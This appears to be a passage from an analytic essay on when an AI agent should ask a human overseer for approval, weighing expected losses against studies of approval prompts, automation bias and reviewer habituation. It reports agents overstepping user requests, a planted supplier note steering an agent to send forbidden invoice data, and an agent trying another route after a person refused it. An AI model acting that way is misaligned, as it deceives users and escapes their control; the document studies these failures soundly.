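In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct measurement of *h* for programmers approving an agent's commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

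The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions.

When *h* is 0.136, asking about the customer records has an expected loss of 13.64, compared with 10 for deleting them immediately. The agent should ask an overseer like this only if its own probability of being right is below about 0.63.

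Having testers review the commands that auto mode allowed would also have added little. Testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5%, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved.

Anthropic ran the study on its own product, a week before making it the default for many customers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose and may not have known what a command would destroy. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of over-reliance on AI when experts did tasks from their own work. An overseer who knows the customers might therefore do much better than the testers. But the planted commands were obviously dangerous, and two customers who share a company account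 are harder to spot. The comparison also leaves out how often the testers and auto mode refused harmless commands.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, particularly about attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

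A poor checker can still be worth consulting when mistakes are serious enough. If a wrong deletion causes a loss of 1,000, deleting at once has an expected loss of 100, and asking someone with the testers' average detection rate lowers that to 91.4. The two options break even when *h* is 0.05, which is about the rate the testers had fallen to after 50 prompts.

### Commands and plans

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts and 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that users review plans more carefully.

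However, a low rejection rate doesn't show that a reviewer is missing bad commands, because a careful reviewer will approve nearly every command if nearly all of them are safe. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands, and a user may reject a workable plan after thinking of something better. The 3% figure is informative only alongside an estimate of how many requests are bad. If 10% of the database agent's deletions were wrong and the overseer rejected 3% of all its requests, *h* could be at most 0.3, even if every rejection was justified. If only 1% were wrong, the same overseer might be catching them all.

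Still, users can judge a plan mainly by comparing it with what they want, which they know better than the agent does, while judging a command requires them to work out what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run.

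Describing actions in plain language seems to help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the ones that overreached. With *h* at 0.596, asking about the customer records would have an expected loss of 9.04, slightly less than the loss from acting alone.

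The average covers actions that these participants treated very differently. Only 21% let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling, about 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. The agent therefore needs a separate value of *h* for each kind of question.

### Showing what an action will do

An approval prompt can describe the next step accurately and still leave out what makes it wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. Several steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable, so the user sees no reason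 to refuse.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, who made 960 decisions. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also gave the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth combined the facts in the third into a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

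Better information made people refuse more good requests as well as more bad ones. If the overseer wrongly refuses to delete a duplicate, the loss is 20, the same figure used earlier for leaving duplicates in place. Since 90% of the agent's deletions are right, refusing a fraction *f* of those adds 0.9 × 20 × *f* = 18 × *f* to the expected loss from asking. The last column below applies the volunteers' error rates to the customer records.

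| Prompt | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused | Median decision time | Expected loss from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds | 12.00 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds | 11.13 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds | 10.50 |
| Consequence stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds | 9.97 |

Even the best prompt only matches the expected loss of 10 from acting alone. Yan's participants blocked 5.9% of the actions their task required, and counting these wrong refusals also raises their expected loss from 9.04 to about 10.1. These totals depend heavily on the loss of 20 assigned to each wrong refusal. If refusing a deletion caused no loss, the best prompt would reduce the total to 7.42.

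Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After adjustment, stating the consequence was 7.9 percentage points better than providing the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Both groups approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Half of the requests in the study were bad, far more than an overseer would normally see, so people may be less suspicious at work.

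### When the machine's advice changes the answer

An approval prompt usually contains the agent's recommendation, which can influence the person's judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

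*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. With the very experienced readers' rate as *h* (0.455), asking about the customer records would come to 10.45, slightly worse than acting alone. But the researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would get wrong, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

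An AI can also mislead people when it flags nothing. In a smaller study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI received diagnostic suggestions from a language model. Despite the training, those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm.

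*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among medical experts estimating the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments made with AI help, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical cut-off 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

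People also defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check, according to studies cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is a problem for agents, because the cases they most need help with are often hard for the overseer to check too.

One remedy is to withhold the AI's guess and ask the person to decide. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this with 198 people looking for animals in wildlife photographs that were difficult for an AI. Participants were right 60.4% of the time when told that the AI had deferred to them and 57.4% when not told. Seeing the AI's guess lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. They did best, at 61.9%, when they were told about the deferral but not shown the guess. Bondi and colleagues suspect that this message made people concentrate harder, because it implied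 that the picture was difficult.

The same approach had a serious drawback in a medical study. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, and an AI system estimated the likelihood of each condition. Some clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the system's wrong estimates.

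| On the conditions the AI got wrong | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 40% |
| AI's wrong estimate shown | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 42% | 41% |

Withholding incorrect estimates stopped the clinicians from overtreating patients but not from undertreating them. Jabbour and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Some clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the condition was absent, or the conditions with visible estimates may have come to mind more easily. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice and by 2 points among those who had.

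Bondi and colleagues' participants answered one yes-or-no question about each picture, while the clinicians in the other study saw estimates for some conditions and gaps for others. The database agent could therefore ask "Do these two entries belong to the same customer?" without first saying that it is 90% sure they do. If it reports firm conclusions about most of the records and leaves a few open, the overseer may take the gaps as a sign that nothing is wrong. The results also raise a problem for rules learned from past cases, such as CoDoC's in breast screening, because clinicians might decide differently when they know that a machine has passed them the case.

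### How often agents stop, and what it takes from people

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to Cosmic, a software company that wrote about the study, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

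Users' interruptions suggest that Claude sometimes fails to ask when it should. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Asking for that context at the start might have prevented some of these interruptions, though an agent can't ask about something it doesn't know is missing. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

As users gain experience, they approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening, and argues against rules that require a person to approve every action. Experienced users may also interrupt more because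 they attempt harder tasks.

Monitoring an agent also takes effort. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) found in *When Should Users Check?* that people who could take control of an agent at any time still didn't know when to check on it. Most disliked checking only at the end, because one early mistake could ruin everything after it. But checking every step was tedious, and one participant would rather have done the job without the agent.

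Zhou and colleagues built a model for choosing when a person should check an agent's work. It adds up the expected time the person spends confirming the work, finding the first mistake, correcting it and waiting for the agent to redo the later steps, then picks the checkpoints that minimize the total. In a test with 48 people, these checkpoints cut task completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The model assumes that the person always judges the work correctly, but in an earlier part of the study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials.

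A question can also make later answers worse. Among Anthropic's testers, *h* fell from about 0.17 to 0.05 as prompts accumulated. If a wrong deletion counts as a loss of 1,000, the overseer's review prevents an expected loss of 17 per question early in a session but only 5 after 50 prompts, which is no more than the loss from asking. An agent with one dangerous deletion to make should therefore not ask about fifty harmless ones first. The fall may be partly due to tiredness, in which case asking fewer questions in an equally long session would help less.

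Something similar may happen over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

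Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than earned trust, because a reviewer whose trust was earned would still inspect the code as closely as before. But better code would also attract fewer comments, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents' code had improved. The median wait for a reviewer's response also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, possibly because of a growing backlog. If an agent can't continue without an answer, this delay could matter more than the few minutes the person spends on the review.

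Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also suggest that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

### Wishes and authority

All of these calculations treat the overseer as someone who checks for mistakes. The main reply is that people can be poor at spotting a dangerous command and still be the best source on what they want. Suppose the agent's 10% doubt is entirely about whether the overseer wants to keep both entries for the sales teams. If the overseer answers that question correctly 95% of the time, asking has an expected loss of 5.5, provided the agent's plan is otherwise sound and the overseer never wrongly rejects it. If the doubt is instead about a hidden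 fault, and the overseer is no better than Anthropic's testers at catching it, the expected loss is 13.64. The agent reports 0.90 confidence in both cases, so it must know what it doubts before deciding whether to ask.

However, people's answers about what they want are not perfectly stable. When Yan's participants approved every action themselves, the results matched the preferences they had stated just before the task about 75% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be mistakes, but people can also reasonably change their minds when they see the details.

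The overseer may also have authority that the agent lacks. Calling the airport went beyond the task Yan set, but a user can make such a call legitimate by approving it. In the database example, suppose that deleting records without permission is itself a harm of size *A*, even when the records are duplicates. Acting alone then has an expected loss of 10 + *A*, and asking someone who catches only 13.6% of bad plans is still worthwhile if *A* is more than 3.64.

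This argument works best when the person understands what they are authorising. In Hossain and colleagues' example, the user can let the auditor see the raw invoices but has already said not to send them. If the prompt mentions only the file name, the user's approval doesn't show that they have changed their mind.

Many people seem to want the final say even if they will usually agree. Yan had a third group of participants set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, rather than "allow" or "never". When the agent asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved 67%, compared with 40% for the people who had to approve every action. They felt about as much in control as the other groups, although the agent carried out more actions that nobody had requested.
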